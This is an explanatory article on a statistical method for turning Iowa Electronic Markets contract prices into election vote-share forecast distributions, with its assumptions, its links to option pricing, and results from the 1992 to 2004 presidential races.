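# "Memoirs of an Indifferent Trader": estimating election forecast distributions from Iowa Electronic Markets prices

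## The Iowa contracts and the indifferent trader

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose final value depends on a future event, such as an election. Researchers and journalists commonly read the prices as forecasts. For example, if a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins and trades at 60 cents, they take the candidate's chance of winning to be 60%. Exchanges often run several contracts on the same election, and the value of each depends on a different feature of the result. In *Memoirs of an indifferent trader*, Berg, Geweke and Rietz (2010) worked out how to combine the prices of these contracts into one forecast distribution, which gives a probability for every possible vote share. They applied the method to Iowa Electronic Markets prices from the last 100 days before the US presidential elections of 1992, 1996, 2000 and 2004.

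### The exchange and its contracts

Business faculty at the University of Iowa run the exchange for research and teaching, according to Iowa Electronic Markets' *About IEM*. Traders invest between $5 and $500 of real money per account. Erikson and Wlezien (2008) date modern political markets to the exchange's launch in 1988, with a market on the presidential election between George H. W. Bush and Michael Dukakis. The exchange still operates with the same investment limits, as the prospectus for its *2026 U.S. House Control Winner-Takes-All Market* shows. Several hundred traders were active in each of the four presidential elections in the paper.

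The 2004 election had all three kinds of contract that the method uses. A vote-share contract pays $1 times a candidate's share of the popular vote. John Kerry took 48.8% of the two-party vote, which counts only Democratic and Republican ballots, so his contract paid $0.488 and George W. Bush's paid $0.512.

A winner-takes-all contract pays $1 if the named candidate wins the most popular votes and nothing otherwise, regardless of who becomes president. The exchange applied this rule in the *2000 U.S. Presidential Election Winner-Takes-All Market* and paid out on Al Gore, as the blogger Daniel (2004) pointed out in *More on the Iowa Electronic Markets*.

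An interval contract pays $1 if the vote share falls in a stated range and nothing otherwise. On September 21, 2004, six weeks before the vote, the exchange split each winner-takes-all contract in two. Holders of the Bush contract received one contract that would pay if Bush won between 50% and 52% of the two-party vote and another that would pay if he won more than 52%. Holders of the Kerry contract received the matching pair for Kerry. Bush won 51.2%, so the contract for Bush winning 50% to 52% paid $1 and the other three paid nothing.

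To a trader who cares only about expected profit, a Democratic vote-share contract is worth E(*f*), the mean of her distribution for the Democrat's share of the vote, *f*. The winner-takes-all contract is worth P(*f* > 0.5), her probability that the Democrat gets more than half. Berg and colleagues call these values *v* and *w*. If *v* is 52%, the Democrat is close to a certain winner when the share can hardly stray from 52%, but only a modest favorite when 45% and 59% are both plausible. Comparing *v* with *w* therefore gives some idea of how wide the distribution is, which neither price could give alone. Interval contracts add detail because each gives information about the probability that *f* falls within a particular range.

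### From quotes to bounds

At any moment a contract has a bid, the highest price a buyer is offering, and an ask, the lowest price a seller will accept. Berg and colleagues recorded both at midnight each day. Prices move in steps of a tenth of a cent, and for most contracts from 1996 onward the gap between bid and ask was under half a cent.

The exchange also buys and sells unit portfolios, each containing one of every contract in a market, for $1 at any time. The exchange takes no risk because the contracts in a unit portfolio always pay exactly $1 in total. Traders therefore have two ways to enter or exit any position. A trader who wants a Democratic contract can buy it at the ask, or buy a unit portfolio for $1 and sell the Republican contract at its bid, for a net cost of $1 minus the Republican bid. A trader who wants to get rid of a Democratic contract can sell it at the bid, or buy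 a Republican contract at the ask and sell the pair to the exchange for $1, netting $1 minus the Republican ask.

Now imagine a trader who is risk-neutral (she cares only about expected profit), pays no transaction costs, and would not change any portfolio at current prices, whatever that portfolio happened to contain. Berg and colleagues call her the indifferent trader. If she leaves every portfolio alone, then no available trade can offer her an expected profit, and that requirement confines her beliefs:

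max(Democratic bid, 1 − Republican ask) ≤ E(*f*) ≤ min(Democratic ask, 1 − Republican bid)

Suppose the Democratic vote-share contract has a bid of $0.510 and an ask of $0.518, and the Republican contract has a bid of $0.485 and an ask of $0.492. The lower bound is the larger of 0.510 and 1 − 0.492 = 0.508, so it is 0.510. The upper bound is the smaller of 0.518 and 1 − 0.485 = 0.515, so it is 0.515. If the trader expected the Democrat to get 52%, she would buy a unit portfolio for $1 and sell the Republican contract for $0.485. She would then hold a Democratic contract that cost her $0.515 and that she thought was worth $0.520. If she expected 50.5%, she would sell Democratic contracts at $0.510, again expecting to gain half a cent on each. She has no reason to trade only if she expects a share between 51% and 51.5%.

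The same argument gives bounds on P(*f* > 0.5) from winner-takes-all quotes, and on the probability of each range from interval quotes. In a market with more than two contracts, the indirect route is to trade all the others at once, so the bounds use the sum of their bids or asks. If the trader paid trading costs, the bounds would be slightly wider, which the method can accommodate.

The width of the bounds depends on how actively the market trades. In the *2026 Congressional Control Market*, the contract for a Democratic House and a Republican Senate had a bid of $0.510 and an ask of $0.735 on January 31, 2026. Buying a unit portfolio and selling the other four contracts lowers the upper bound only to $0.730. An indifferent trader could therefore assign that outcome any probability from 51% to 73%, whereas the bounds in the presidential markets were usually a cent or less apart.

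Occasionally the bounds cross. On September 8, 2004, Daniel found bids of $0.454 for the Democratic winner-takes-all contract and $0.556 for the Republican one. They totaled $1.01, so anyone could buy a unit portfolio for $1, sell both halves and keep a cent. The lower bound on Kerry's chance was at least 0.454 and the upper bound at most 0.444, and no belief can satisfy both. In the *Supplement to “Memoirs of an indifferent trader”* (2010), Berg and colleagues assume that the trader takes such riskless profits and does nothing more. This leaves her portfolio unchanged, because she has only bought and resold unit portfolios. They scale the bids down until they add up to $1, which here would give a single value of just under 0.45. They also tried keeping the looser of the conflicting bounds, which made the distributions a little smoother but otherwise changed them little.

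### Prices and the beliefs of real traders

Nothing so far depends on what actual traders think, and researchers have long argued about whether prediction market prices reveal it. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, argued that a price need not equal the traders' average belief, even under assumptions favorable to the market. In Manski's model, traders are risk-neutral, take the price as given and have fixed budgets unrelated to their opinions. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than its price π spends her whole budget on the contract, and everyone else spends theirs on the opposite contract. The exchange issues the two contracts together for $1, so a fraction π of all the money must go into the first. The price therefore settles where the fraction of traders with beliefs above π equals π.

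This leaves a wide range of possible average beliefs. Manski's example is a contract on the removal of Saddam Hussein by June 2003, which traded at 0.75 in October 2002. In the model, 75% of traders thought the probability was higher than 0.75, but the price doesn't show how much higher. If those traders were barely above 0.75 and the rest thought the event impossible, the average belief was about 0.56. If they were certain of it and the rest were just below 0.75, the average was about 0.94. At a price of π, the mean belief lies between π² and 2π − π². At a price of 0.5, the range is 0.25 to 0.75, too wide to be much help in a close election. Manski added that even this result is fragile, because risk aversion or a link between wealth and opinion would change the equation.

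Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had picked the worst case. Real people seldom stake everything on a small edge. A standard way to model this caution is logarithmic utility, in which each extra dollar matters less the richer a trader is. Under this assumption, the number of contracts each trader buys is proportional to the gap between her belief and the price. Purchases and sales balance only when these gaps cancel out, which happens when the price equals the average belief. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief instead.

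For other degrees of caution, Wolfers and Zitzewitz had to compute the answer numerically. When traders' beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was typically within about one point of the average belief, though the gap was larger for risk-neutral traders. The error grew as beliefs became more dispersed and was largest for prices near $0 or $1.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also had some evidence from the 2004 race. On the eve of the election, a contract on Bush's re-election was priced at $0.55 on the commercial exchange Tradesports, while polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. They fitted several distributions of belief and several attitudes to risk to those two figures, and the implied average probability of a Bush win was between 0.54 and 0.59 every time. This evidence comes from only one price and assumes that the public resembles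 the traders. For a more direct check, they used a football-forecasting contest in which an average of 1,320 players per game stated their probabilities. Market prices stayed close to the average of those probabilities.

Both sides' algebra is right, so the dispute is about how people bet and how much their opinions differ. Manski's widest gaps between price and average belief require a crowd split into two camps, one of them holding an extreme view. For the middling prices of a contested presidential election, Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem to have the stronger case.

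Berg and colleagues do not need either side to be right. They write that their results "in no way rely on whether or not an indifferent trader actually exists", and they treat the beliefs of actual traders as a separate issue. The indifferent trader is a device for finding which distributions of *f* fit all the quotes at once. The width of her distribution is in principle unrelated to disagreement among traders, since every trader on the exchange might share the same very uncertain view of the race. Manski's finding that the dispersion of opinion cannot be inferred from a price is therefore no objection to the method, which estimates width by comparing the prices of different contracts. Because the construction leaves actual traders' beliefs aside, it gives no reason of its own to expect good forecasts. Expecting them requires some grounds for thinking that the prices reflect good information.

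### The bell-curve shortcut

Many distributions fit the quotes on two contracts. Before 2010, researchers usually chose one by assuming a shape. In earlier work with Forrest Nelson, Berg and Rietz had themselves modeled presidential vote shares with a logistic normal curve, a relative of the bell curve that stays between 0 and 1. Others had used the ordinary normal curve.

The normal curve has only two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation, so two prices are normally enough to find both. The mean is *v*. The standard deviation is whatever puts a probability of *w* above one half:

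standard deviation = (*v* − 0.5) / *z*(*w*)

Here *z*(*w*) is the number of standard deviations by which the mean must exceed one half for the probability of a result above one half to be *w*. If *v* = 0.52 and *w* = 0.75, then *z*(*w*) is 0.674 for a normal distribution, so the standard deviation is 0.02/0.674, or about 0.03. The forecast is then 52%, with roughly a two-in-three chance that the result lands between 49% and 55%.

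This works tolerably when one candidate has a clear lead. Near an even race, the formula divides one tiny number by another. With *v* = 0.505 and *w* = 0.55, the standard deviation is 0.040. Raising *v* by a tenth of a cent, the smallest step the exchange allows, increases it to 0.048. Daniel had a related problem in September 2004, when the Kerry vote-share contract stood at 0.491 and the Democratic winner-takes-all contract at 0.454. Daniel treated the second contract as an option on the first, but found no volatility at which the Black–Scholes formula, the standard tool for pricing options, would reproduce the market price. A normal curve can fit the same two prices only with a standard deviation of almost 0.08, which gives a 95% range for Kerry's share of about 34% to 64%, eight weeks before a close election. On other days no normal curve fits.

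When *v* and *w* both equal 0.5, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Any standard deviation fits these prices, because every normal curve centered on one half has half its probability above one half, whether its standard deviation is 0.01 or 0.10. An interval contract would provide the missing information. For example, a price of 0.25 for a Democratic share between 50% and 52% would imply a standard deviation of 0.03. But in 2000 the exchange offered only vote-share and winner-takes-all contracts, so the standard deviation in such an evenly split race has to come from an assumption.

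## Which distributions the prices allow, and how one is chosen

The normal curve is only one of the shapes a forecaster might assume. Berg and colleagues worked out which combinations of *v* and *w* are possible under several common shapes, and under no assumption about shape at all. They then checked these limits against prices from 399 days, taking the midpoint of each day's bounds as the price. (The exchange lost its data for September 28, 1992, so there are not quite 400.)

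### Five propositions

Proposition 1 covers distributions of any shape. At least one fits the two prices if

2*v* − 1 < *w* < 2*v*

The proof uses forecasts with only two possible outcomes. Suppose the Democrat's expected share of the vote, *v*, is 52%. The chance of winning, *w*, is lowest if every defeat is as narrow as possible and every victory as large as possible. A 96% chance of exactly half the vote and a 4% chance of all of it average out to 52%, so *w* can be as low as about 0.04, which is 2*v* − 1. Now suppose *v* is 48%. The chance of winning is highest if every victory is as narrow as possible and every defeat is total. A 96% chance of barely more than half the vote and a 4% chance of none of it average out to about 48%, so *w* can approach but not exceed 0.96, which is 2*v*. These limits rule out very little, and prices on all 399 days satisfied them.

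Propositions 2 to 5 assume particular shapes and are much stricter. The table shows their limits for a Democrat whose expected share is between 50% and 75%. For an expected share between 25% and 50%, the limits are the mirror image.

| Assumed shape | Limit on *w* | Lowest *w* if *v* = 0.515 | Days that break the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | *w* > 2*v* − 1 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Symmetric | *w* > 0.5 | 0.500 | 44 |
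| Symmetric with a single peak | *w* > 1/(4(1 − *v*)) | 0.5155 | 62 |
| Beta | *w* > *v* | 0.515 | 59 |
| Logistic normal | *w* > *v* | 0.515 | 59 |

A symmetric distribution has as much probability above its mean as below it, so if the mean is over one half, the Democrat must have at least an even chance of winning. On 44 days one of the two prices was above 0.5 and the other below it, which no symmetric distribution, including the ordinary normal curve, can match.

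Requiring a single peak tightens the limit. A single-peaked distribution can bring *w* down toward one half only by spreading out, and it is most spread out when it is flat. With a mean of 51.5%, the widest flat distribution runs from 3% to 100% of the vote, and 51.55% of it lies above one half. A lower *w* would require a dip in the middle or a lopsided shape.

The beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion, can lean to one side. As it spreads out, it approaches a forecast in which the candidate gets either every vote or none. To keep the mean at *v*, the chance of getting every vote must be *v*, so *w* falls toward *v* but never reaches it. The logistic normal curve, which assumes that log(*f*/(1 − *f*)) follows a bell curve, has the same limit. Berg and colleagues show in their supplement that this limit holds for a class of similar curves, so switching to a close relative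 of the logistic normal would not remove it.

The last three shapes in the table fit the prices worst on August 17, 2004. The midpoints were *v* = 0.5150 and *w* = 0.4948, so the indifferent trader expected Kerry to get 51.5% of the two-party vote but gave him slightly less than an even chance of winning it. The winner-takes-all price was about two cents too low for any of those shapes. A lopsided forecast can fit both prices. For example, a 50.5% chance that Kerry gets 49% and a 49.5% chance that he gets 54% would match them almost exactly.

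### How often the standard curves really fail

These counts use midpoints, but the indifferent trader can hold any belief between the bounds. If the bounds on *v* are 0.498 and 0.503, the midpoint is just above one half, but *v* itself could be on either side. Berg and colleagues found only 23 days, or about 6%, on which *v* and *w* lay on opposite sides of one half throughout their ranges. They don't give a similar count for the stricter beta and logistic normal limits. It must be between 23 and 59, since a day can break the limit throughout its ranges only if its midpoints also break it.

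Some of the conflicts in 2000 may also come from how the paper defines the vote share. That year both markets counted Democratic, Republican and Reform votes, and the winner-takes-all contract paid on a plurality. If the Reform candidate took 3%, a Democrat could win with just over 48.5%. But the paper treats *w* as the probability of getting more than half of the three-party vote. The paper's largest conflict with symmetry was on October 2, 2000, when *v* was 0.4875 and *w* was 0.6005. If traders expected the Reform candidate to get more than 2.5%, a symmetric distribution could have fitted those prices.

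Berg and colleagues conclude that forecasters "must" avoid the common curves. That seems too strong for a race with a clear leader, where a common curve works well enough as a shortcut. But the failures occur when the race is nearly even, which is when people are likely to care most about the forecast. A curve can also satisfy the limits and be absurd, like the very wide normal curve for Kerry in September 2004. The case for a more flexible method is strongest for a program that has to publish a distribution every day, whatever the prices are.

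### Choosing one distribution

To avoid assuming a shape for the distribution, Berg and colleagues represent the range of possible vote shares by 100 points, from 0.5% to 99.5% in steps of one percentage point. The unknowns are the probabilities at these points, *p*₁ to *p*₁₀₀. Finer grids gave essentially the same results.

The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to one. They must also respect the bounds from the market. If *a*ᵢ is the vote share at point *i*, the two basic contracts require:

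lower bound on *v* ≤ Σ *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ ≤ upper bound on *v*

lower bound on *w* ≤ *p*₅₁ + *p*₅₂ + … + *p*₁₀₀ ≤ upper bound on *w*

Interval contracts similarly limit the total probability in other ranges. The prices give between 4 and 12 inequalities in total, far too few to determine 100 unknowns. If two different distributions satisfy the inequalities, every weighted average of the two does too, so there are usually infinitely many candidates.

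The prior ranks these candidates. It favors distributions that are smooth and concentrated, and it does so by charging a penalty for roughness and another for probability far from the mean. The estimate is the distribution that satisfies all the constraints and has the lowest total penalty:

minimize ½(*K*/τ²) Σ (*d*ᵢ² + *d*ᵢ*d*ᵢ₊₁) + Σ exp(*c*|*a*ᵢ − *m*|) *p*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − 2*p*ᵢ₊₁ + *p*ᵢ₊₂, *m* is the midpoint of the bounds on *v*, and *K* is a constant that depends on the number of grid points. τ and *c* control the strength of the two penalties.

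The roughness penalty depends on *d*ᵢ, the second difference, which measures how sharply the distribution bends. If three neighboring probabilities are 1%, 2% and 3%, they lie on a straight line and the second difference is zero. If they are 1%, 3% and 1%, it is −4 percentage points. Because the differences are squared, one sharp spike adds much more to the penalty than several gentle bends do.

Smoothness alone would favor very wide distributions, because a flat line doesn't bend at all. The concentration penalty works against this. Berg and colleagues set *c* to 20, so a unit of probability costs 1 at the mean, 2.7 at a distance of 5 percentage points, 7.4 at 10 points and 55 at 20 points. A landslide is still possible under this rule, but the estimate will give it much probability only if the prices require it. (The published version of the combined formula applies the exponential twice,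 which would make distant outcomes the cheapest. The formula above uses the penalty as the paper defines it just beforehand.)

In Bayesian terms, the total penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior density, up to a constant. The prices rule out every distribution that violates a bound and leave the ranking of the others unchanged, so the allowed distribution with the lowest penalty is the posterior mode.

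A prior should not depend on the prices, but the concentration penalty does, because it measures distance from *m*, the midpoint of that day's vote-share bounds. Berg and colleagues originally defined the penalty using the distribution's own mean, but that makes the problem harder to solve, so they substituted *m*. They argue that the difference should be small when the bounds are so close together.

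With this substitution, the problem becomes a quadratic program, which minimizes a function with only squares, products and linear terms, subject to linear constraints. The penalty is bowl-shaped, so a solver can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. If a price limit stops the penalty from falling further, that limit is a binding bound. The solver also reports how quickly the penalty would fall if the bound were relaxed. This rate, called a Lagrange multiplier or shadow price, measures how strongly each price pulls the estimate away from what the prior favors.

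The program has no solution if the bounds contradict each other. When the trader's arbitrage has reduced a market's crossed bounds to a single value, the program treats that value as exact. In 1992, two separate markets offered bets on whether Clinton would beat Bush, and their prices often conflicted. Berg and colleagues assumed that arbitrage would move only the price in the more thinly traded market and would stop as soon as the conflict disappeared. Using the loosest bounds instead sometimes produced distributions with fewer peaks, so a few of the peaks in the published estimates may depend on this choice.

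### How much the settings matter

Berg and colleagues tried various settings and chose τ = 1 and *c* = 20. They judged the settings by whether the resulting distributions looked reasonable and did not test which would have forecast past elections best.

The paper illustrates the effect of other settings with prices from October 28, 1992. Lower values of either setting make the distribution smoother and push more probability into the tails. Cutting both settings by more than half produced a distribution wider than one based only on the results of presidential elections since 1868. In some cases, low settings also produced extra peaks far out in the tails. Higher values have the opposite effect and eventually concentrate the probability on a few points at the edges of the interval contracts. More than doubling both settings gave many of the 1992 and 2004 distributions several separate peaks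 with little probability between them.

Halving or doubling the settings changed the results only moderately. But the prior matters more on some days than others, because some sets of prices contain much less information. In an evenly split race with no interval contracts, where the normal-curve formula breaks down, the program still returns a distribution with a definite width, but that width comes entirely from τ and *c*. A reader could easily mistake it for information from the market.

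### A single answer from many

The calculation was fast enough for live use. Even with the most complicated set of bounds, it took 0.4 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. During the 2008 presidential campaign, Berg and colleagues published distributions on the exchange's website, updating them every minute for several months. The program solved more than 100,000 problems in a row without a failure.

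This shows that the software was reliable, but not how precisely the prices determine the distribution. The method's main limitation is that it gives only the posterior mode, which is the admissible distribution most probable under the prior, and doesn't show how much the other admissible distributions differ from it.

Distributions that fit the same prices can be very different. When *v* = 0.52 and *w* = 0.75, as before, the normal curve that fits gives the Democrat a 37% chance of getting more than 53% of the vote. A forecast with a 75% chance of a 54% vote share and a 25% chance of 46% also fits, and it makes that probability 75%. So does a forecast with a 75% chance of 52.7% and a 25% chance of 49.9%, which makes it zero. Using the prior would never produce an estimate as jagged as those last two, but there are many smoother distributions in between, and the published estimate doesn't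 show how much they vary.

A researcher could draw thousands of distributions from the posterior to see how much they vary, instead of reporting only the mode. Berg and colleagues describe this as straightforward but slow, and they left it out because they wanted to publish results in real time.

### The same problem in option markets

Recovering the trader's distribution is very similar to a problem that financial economists have studied since the 1970s, although Berg and colleagues call it "a well framed but unexplored question". A call option on a stock index pays the amount by which the index exceeds a fixed level, the strike price, on a given date. Options with different strikes therefore contain information about different parts of the index's distribution, much as interval contracts do for an election forecast.

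*Option Implied Risk-Neutral Distributions and Implied Binomial Trees* (Jackwerth, 1999), a review of this research, credits Breeden and Litzenberger with an exact formula from 1978. The second derivative of the call price with respect to the strike gives the price of $1 paid only if the index ends at that strike. To see why, suppose the index can take only whole-number values. A trader who buys one call with a strike of 99, sells two with a strike of 100 and buys one with a strike of 101 receives $1 if the index ends at exactly 100 and nothing otherwise. Apart from interest, the cost of this combination is the probability that a risk-neutral trader would assign to 100.

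The formula needs a price at every possible strike, but real markets offer only some strikes. Jackwerth and Rubinstein (1996), in *Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices*, filled the gaps much as Berg and colleagues later did, by choosing the probabilities that minimized a penalty while remaining consistent with the observed prices of S&P 500 options. One version of the penalty measured distance from a standard curve, and another measured roughness. They too found that a standard curve could mislead. After the 1987 crash, option prices implied that a fall of about 36% in a year was roughly ten times as likely as it was under the usual lognormal model.

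Berg and colleagues cite neither of these earlier papers. Their own contributions include the limits on *v* and *w*, the concentration penalty, and the application to elections, where there are far fewer contracts.

Jackwerth and Rubinstein found that different penalties led to nearly the same distribution. Jackwerth explains that 10 to 15 option prices usually constrain the distribution so tightly that almost any reasonable method gives a similar result, except in the tails. With only a few prices, the methods can give very different results. The Iowa markets never offered more than a handful of different thresholds, and in 1996 and 2000 they had only one.

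Maximum entropy, one of the methods in Jackwerth's review, shows how large the divergence can be. It chooses the distribution that adds as little information as possible to what the prices contain. If it starts from a flat distribution, with *v* = 0.52 and *w* = 0.75, it gives the Democrat about a one-in-five chance of getting less than a quarter of the vote, which is implausible in an American election. The concentration penalty prevents such results by adding an assumption about elections that can't be inferred from the two prices.

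Option researchers had also addressed the lack of a measure of uncertainty. Hartvig, Jensen and Pedersen (1999), in *Risk neutral densities of the ‘Christmas tree’ type*, used a Bayesian method on S&P 500 options and drew a large sample of distributions from the posterior to see how much the distributions consistent with the prices varied. Without such a measure, it is hard to know whether a change in shape means anything. Jackwerth complained that researchers often compared distributions from before and after news and judged by eye, without a statistical test, that the tails were fatter.

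Newer prediction markets reduce the problem by listing more contracts. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) uses prices from Kalshi, a real-money exchange, to recover distributions for inflation figures and other economic releases. The data cover 476 events and more than 5,000 contracts, or over ten per event on average. The study recovers a distribution only when active contracts divide the possible outcomes into at least three ranges. The Iowa markets of 1996 and 2000 would not have qualified, because their winner-takes-all contracts divided the outcomes into two.

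## What the method found in four elections

Many of the 399 estimated distributions are clearly lopsided. Most have a single peak, a minority have two, and a few have more. Berg and colleagues trace most extra peaks to conflicts between contract prices. When no smooth, concentrated distribution fits both the vote-share and the winner-takes-all prices, the program has to put some probability in an odd place. Extra peaks were more common in 1992 and 1996 than in the two later elections, and they tended to persist from one day to the next.

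### How a peak appears and vanishes

On September 22, 1992, the bounds on Bill Clinton's expected share were 0.535 and 0.540, and both bounds on his chance of winning were 0.700. A normal curve could match those prices only with a standard deviation of almost 7 percentage points, far wider than the prior favors. The program set the expected share at 0.535, the lowest value allowed, but still had to add a separate peak at 0.645, a Clinton landslide, to raise the average that far. It also placed a peak just below 0.46, because the interval quotes required a substantial chance that Clinton would get less than 46%.

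A day later both peaks had gone. The vote-share bounds were 0.500 and 0.533, while the winner-takes-all bounds had barely moved, to 0.677 and 0.720. Berg and colleagues describe this as a fall in the vote-share range that resolved the conflict. But the range also widened from 0.5 cents to 3.3 cents, and its top was only 0.2 cents below the previous night's estimate. A trader who expected 53.5% on the first night and 53.3% on the second would have accepted the vote-share quotes on both nights. The landslide peak could have vanished because a high bid disappeared, even if no one had changed their mind about a landslide.

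The paper also reports that the right tail moved sharply outward on days 56 to 59 of the 1992 sample, which it dates to October 19–22. But it counts September 28 as day 65, so those days must be September 19–22. This looks like the same episode, so the strain between the contracts had probably lasted several days.

Another dramatic change, in 1996, may also have a mundane cause. The right side of the distribution almost collapsed on days 20 and 21, which were August 16 and 17 counting back from the election (the paper gives August 18 and 19). Until day 19, the vote-share bounds came from adding up quotes on five pairs of contracts, one for each possible Republican opponent. On August 16, according to the supplement by Berg and colleagues, the exchange delisted every pair except the one for Bob Dole, the nominee. Dole's nomination may have changed traders' views too, but that effect is hard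 to separate from the change in contracts. In both episodes the mean moved noticeably and the median hardly did, so the median is the safer summary when the tails look strange.

Berg and colleagues measured how much the whole distribution changed from day to day by adding up the absolute changes in probability at all 100 points. The total is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the two distributions don't overlap. The average for 1992 was 0.216, roughly twice that for 2000 (0.117), 2004 (0.112) or 1996 (0.092). Half of each figure is the share of probability that moved, so about 11% moved on an average day in 1992 and 5% or 6% in the other years. Calm periods of several weeks alternated with volatile ones, and the changes grew neither larger nor smaller as the election approached. They also weren't systematically related to the width of bid–ask spreads, so vanishing bids can't account for most of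 them.

### October 2, 2000

On October 2, 2000, the day of the largest conflict with symmetry, the indifferent trader expected Al Gore to get less than half the vote (*v* = 0.4875) but gave him a 60% chance of winning it (*w* = 0.6005). Her expected share is a weighted average of what she expects in victory and in defeat:

*v* = *w* × (average winning share) + (1 − *w*) × (average losing share)

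If Gore's vote share averaged 52% in the outcomes where he won, it had to average about 44% in those where he lost. Even if every win was as narrow as possible, his average share in the losing outcomes could be no more than 46.9%. The trader therefore had to believe that Gore would probably win narrowly but, if he lost, would lose clearly, so the estimated distribution had two peaks.

By the next night the upper bound on Gore's expected share had risen from 0.490 to 0.512, and the second peak was gone. The lower bound on his chance of winning rose only from 0.602 to 0.628. (The paper's figures for October 2 are slightly inconsistent, since the midpoint of 0.6005 is below the lower bound of 0.602.) Berg and colleagues give the example of a flat distribution 12.5 points wide, about the typical width of their estimates. Moving it up by one point adds eight points to the probability of getting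 more than half the vote. On that scale, a real rise of 2.2 points in expected share should have added almost 18 cents to Gore's winner-takes-all price. More likely, the vote-share quotes on October 2 were temporarily too low.

Radio Iowa's *electronic market shows potential for historic election* (2000), published on October 12, fits this explanation. It reported that Gore led 55 to 45 in the winner-takes-all market and described the vote-share market as a virtual dead heat. These prices are largely consistent because, by the same rule of thumb, a 55% chance of winning requires an expected vote share only about half a point above the winning threshold.

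Another possible explanation, which Berg and colleagues don't discuss, is the three-party vote count, under which a Democrat could win with less than half the vote. The *IEM Prospectus* for the winner-takes-all market describes how the exchange might split the Democratic contract into one for wins with at least 50% of the three-party vote and one for wins with less. A Reform share of 2.5% would have lowered the winning threshold to 0.4875, exactly Gore's expected share.

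But that only makes the race even, and a symmetric distribution would then give Gore a 50% chance rather than 60%. With a normal curve and a standard deviation of 3 points, the Reform Party would have needed about 4% of the vote for Gore's chance to reach 60%. Its candidate, Pat Buchanan, finished with less than half a percent, which puts the threshold at about 0.498. Unless traders greatly overestimated Buchanan, the three-party definition explains only a small part of the conflict. That night's price for the Reform contract would test this directly. The contract is listed in the Iowa Electronic Markets' *IEM Prospectus* for the vote-share market, and the exchange's archive, *Historical Data (1998-present)*, includes that market.

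### Did traders underprice the favorite?

In 1996 the estimate touched the same bounds, reaching the upper bound on Clinton's chance of winning on all 100 days and the lower bound on his expected vote share on 97. Without these bounds, the prior would have moved the estimate toward a smaller expected share for Clinton, a better chance of winning, or both.

One possible reason is that traders underpriced the favorite. Bettors in many markets overpay for unlikely outcomes and underpay for likely ones, a pattern called longshot bias. Suppose Clinton's expected share was 55% with a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives him a 95% chance of winning. If the winner-takes-all contract traded at only $0.90, the normal-curve formula would give a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Underpricing the favorite therefore makes the estimated distribution too wide. But traders who were more uncertain than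 the prior implies could produce the same two prices, so *v* and *w* alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The other elections give mixed evidence. In 2000 and 2004, the upper bound on the vote share and the lower bound on the chance of winning were the ones that were mostly binding. For a candidate who is behind, as John Kerry was in September 2004, this is the 1996 pattern seen from the underdog's side. His chance of winning looked too high for his expected vote share. Daniel found the Democratic winner-takes-all contract overpriced relative to Kerry's vote-share contract on most days, not only on September 8. In 1992, Clinton led the polls throughout the period, but the bounds that longshot bias predicts were binding less often than the opposite bounds. The lower vote-share bound was binding on 21 days and the upper on 47. For the chance of winning, the upper bound was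 binding on 39 days and the lower on 55.

A few elections can't settle whether favorites were underpriced because, as Berg and Rietz (2019) point out in *Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa Electronic Market*, a probability has to be compared with how often such events happen. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, found that win projections based on polls outperformed winner-takes-all prices between 1988 and 2004. This makes some mispricing plausible but doesn't establish that favorites were underpriced.

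Some evidence also suggests that the vote-share market was partly responsible. When the lower vote-share bound constrained the estimate especially strongly, as measured by its Lagrange multiplier, vote-share prices tended to fall over the next 24 hours. Berg and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and don't report the size of the effect. The effect could arise simply because unusually high quotes tend to fall back. Longshot bias may have contributed to the 1996 pattern, but the data can be explained without it.

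### Narrower than history

Berg and colleagues conclude that their distributions are substantially more concentrated than past election results, and they take this as evidence that the prices are informative. Since 1868, the Democratic share of the two-party vote has had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. (The paper's charts use the elections of 1868–2004, while its conclusion refers to 1868–1988.)

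Part of this result is built into the method. If no price bound is binding, the estimate is simply the shape that the prior likes best, centered near the market's expected share. Its standard deviation is about half the historical figure, or roughly 3.5 points, and Berg and colleagues treat this as the lowest possible value. The estimates reached this floor on October 8, 2000, and on August 27, August 30 and September 1, 2004. They often came close to it in those two years, and across all four elections they were nearer to the floor than to the historical figure on more than half of the days. (On a few days in 1992 they were wider than history.)

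On the four days at the floor, the prices determined the center of the distribution, while its width came entirely from τ and *c*, the settings of the prior.

Still, the prices could have required much wider estimates, and usually they did not. This is informative when one candidate has a clear lead, because winner-takes-all prices can then easily distinguish a narrow distribution from a wide one. A normal curve with a mean of 55% gives the leader a 76% chance of winning if the standard deviation is 7 points, and 92% if it is 3.5. In an even race, the chance is 50% with either standard deviation. The claim that traders had information beyond the historical record therefore has better support in 1996, when Clinton was well ahead, than in 2000, when the race was close and there were no interval contracts.

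New contracts provided a further check on the estimated widths. In September 2004 the exchange added contracts with thresholds at 48% and 52%, and for the last three weeks of the 1992 campaign it offered one with a threshold at 58%. If the prior had been imposing a badly wrong width, the estimates should have jumped when these prices became available. Berg and colleagues saw no unusual changes. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the widths are reasonable, although it comes from two occasions and was judged by eye.

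The paper does not score its distributions against the election results. Doing so would not have proved much, because the 100 or so distributions for each election all concern the same result, and four results are too few to tell whether outcomes given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time.

### Why the spread did not shrink

Berg and colleagues found no systematic tendency for forecasts to become more certain as an election approached. The distributions may have narrowed a little late in the 1996 campaign, but they may have widened in 1992 and 2004. They infer that traders were following an electorate whose preferences kept changing, rather than gradually learning a fixed outcome.

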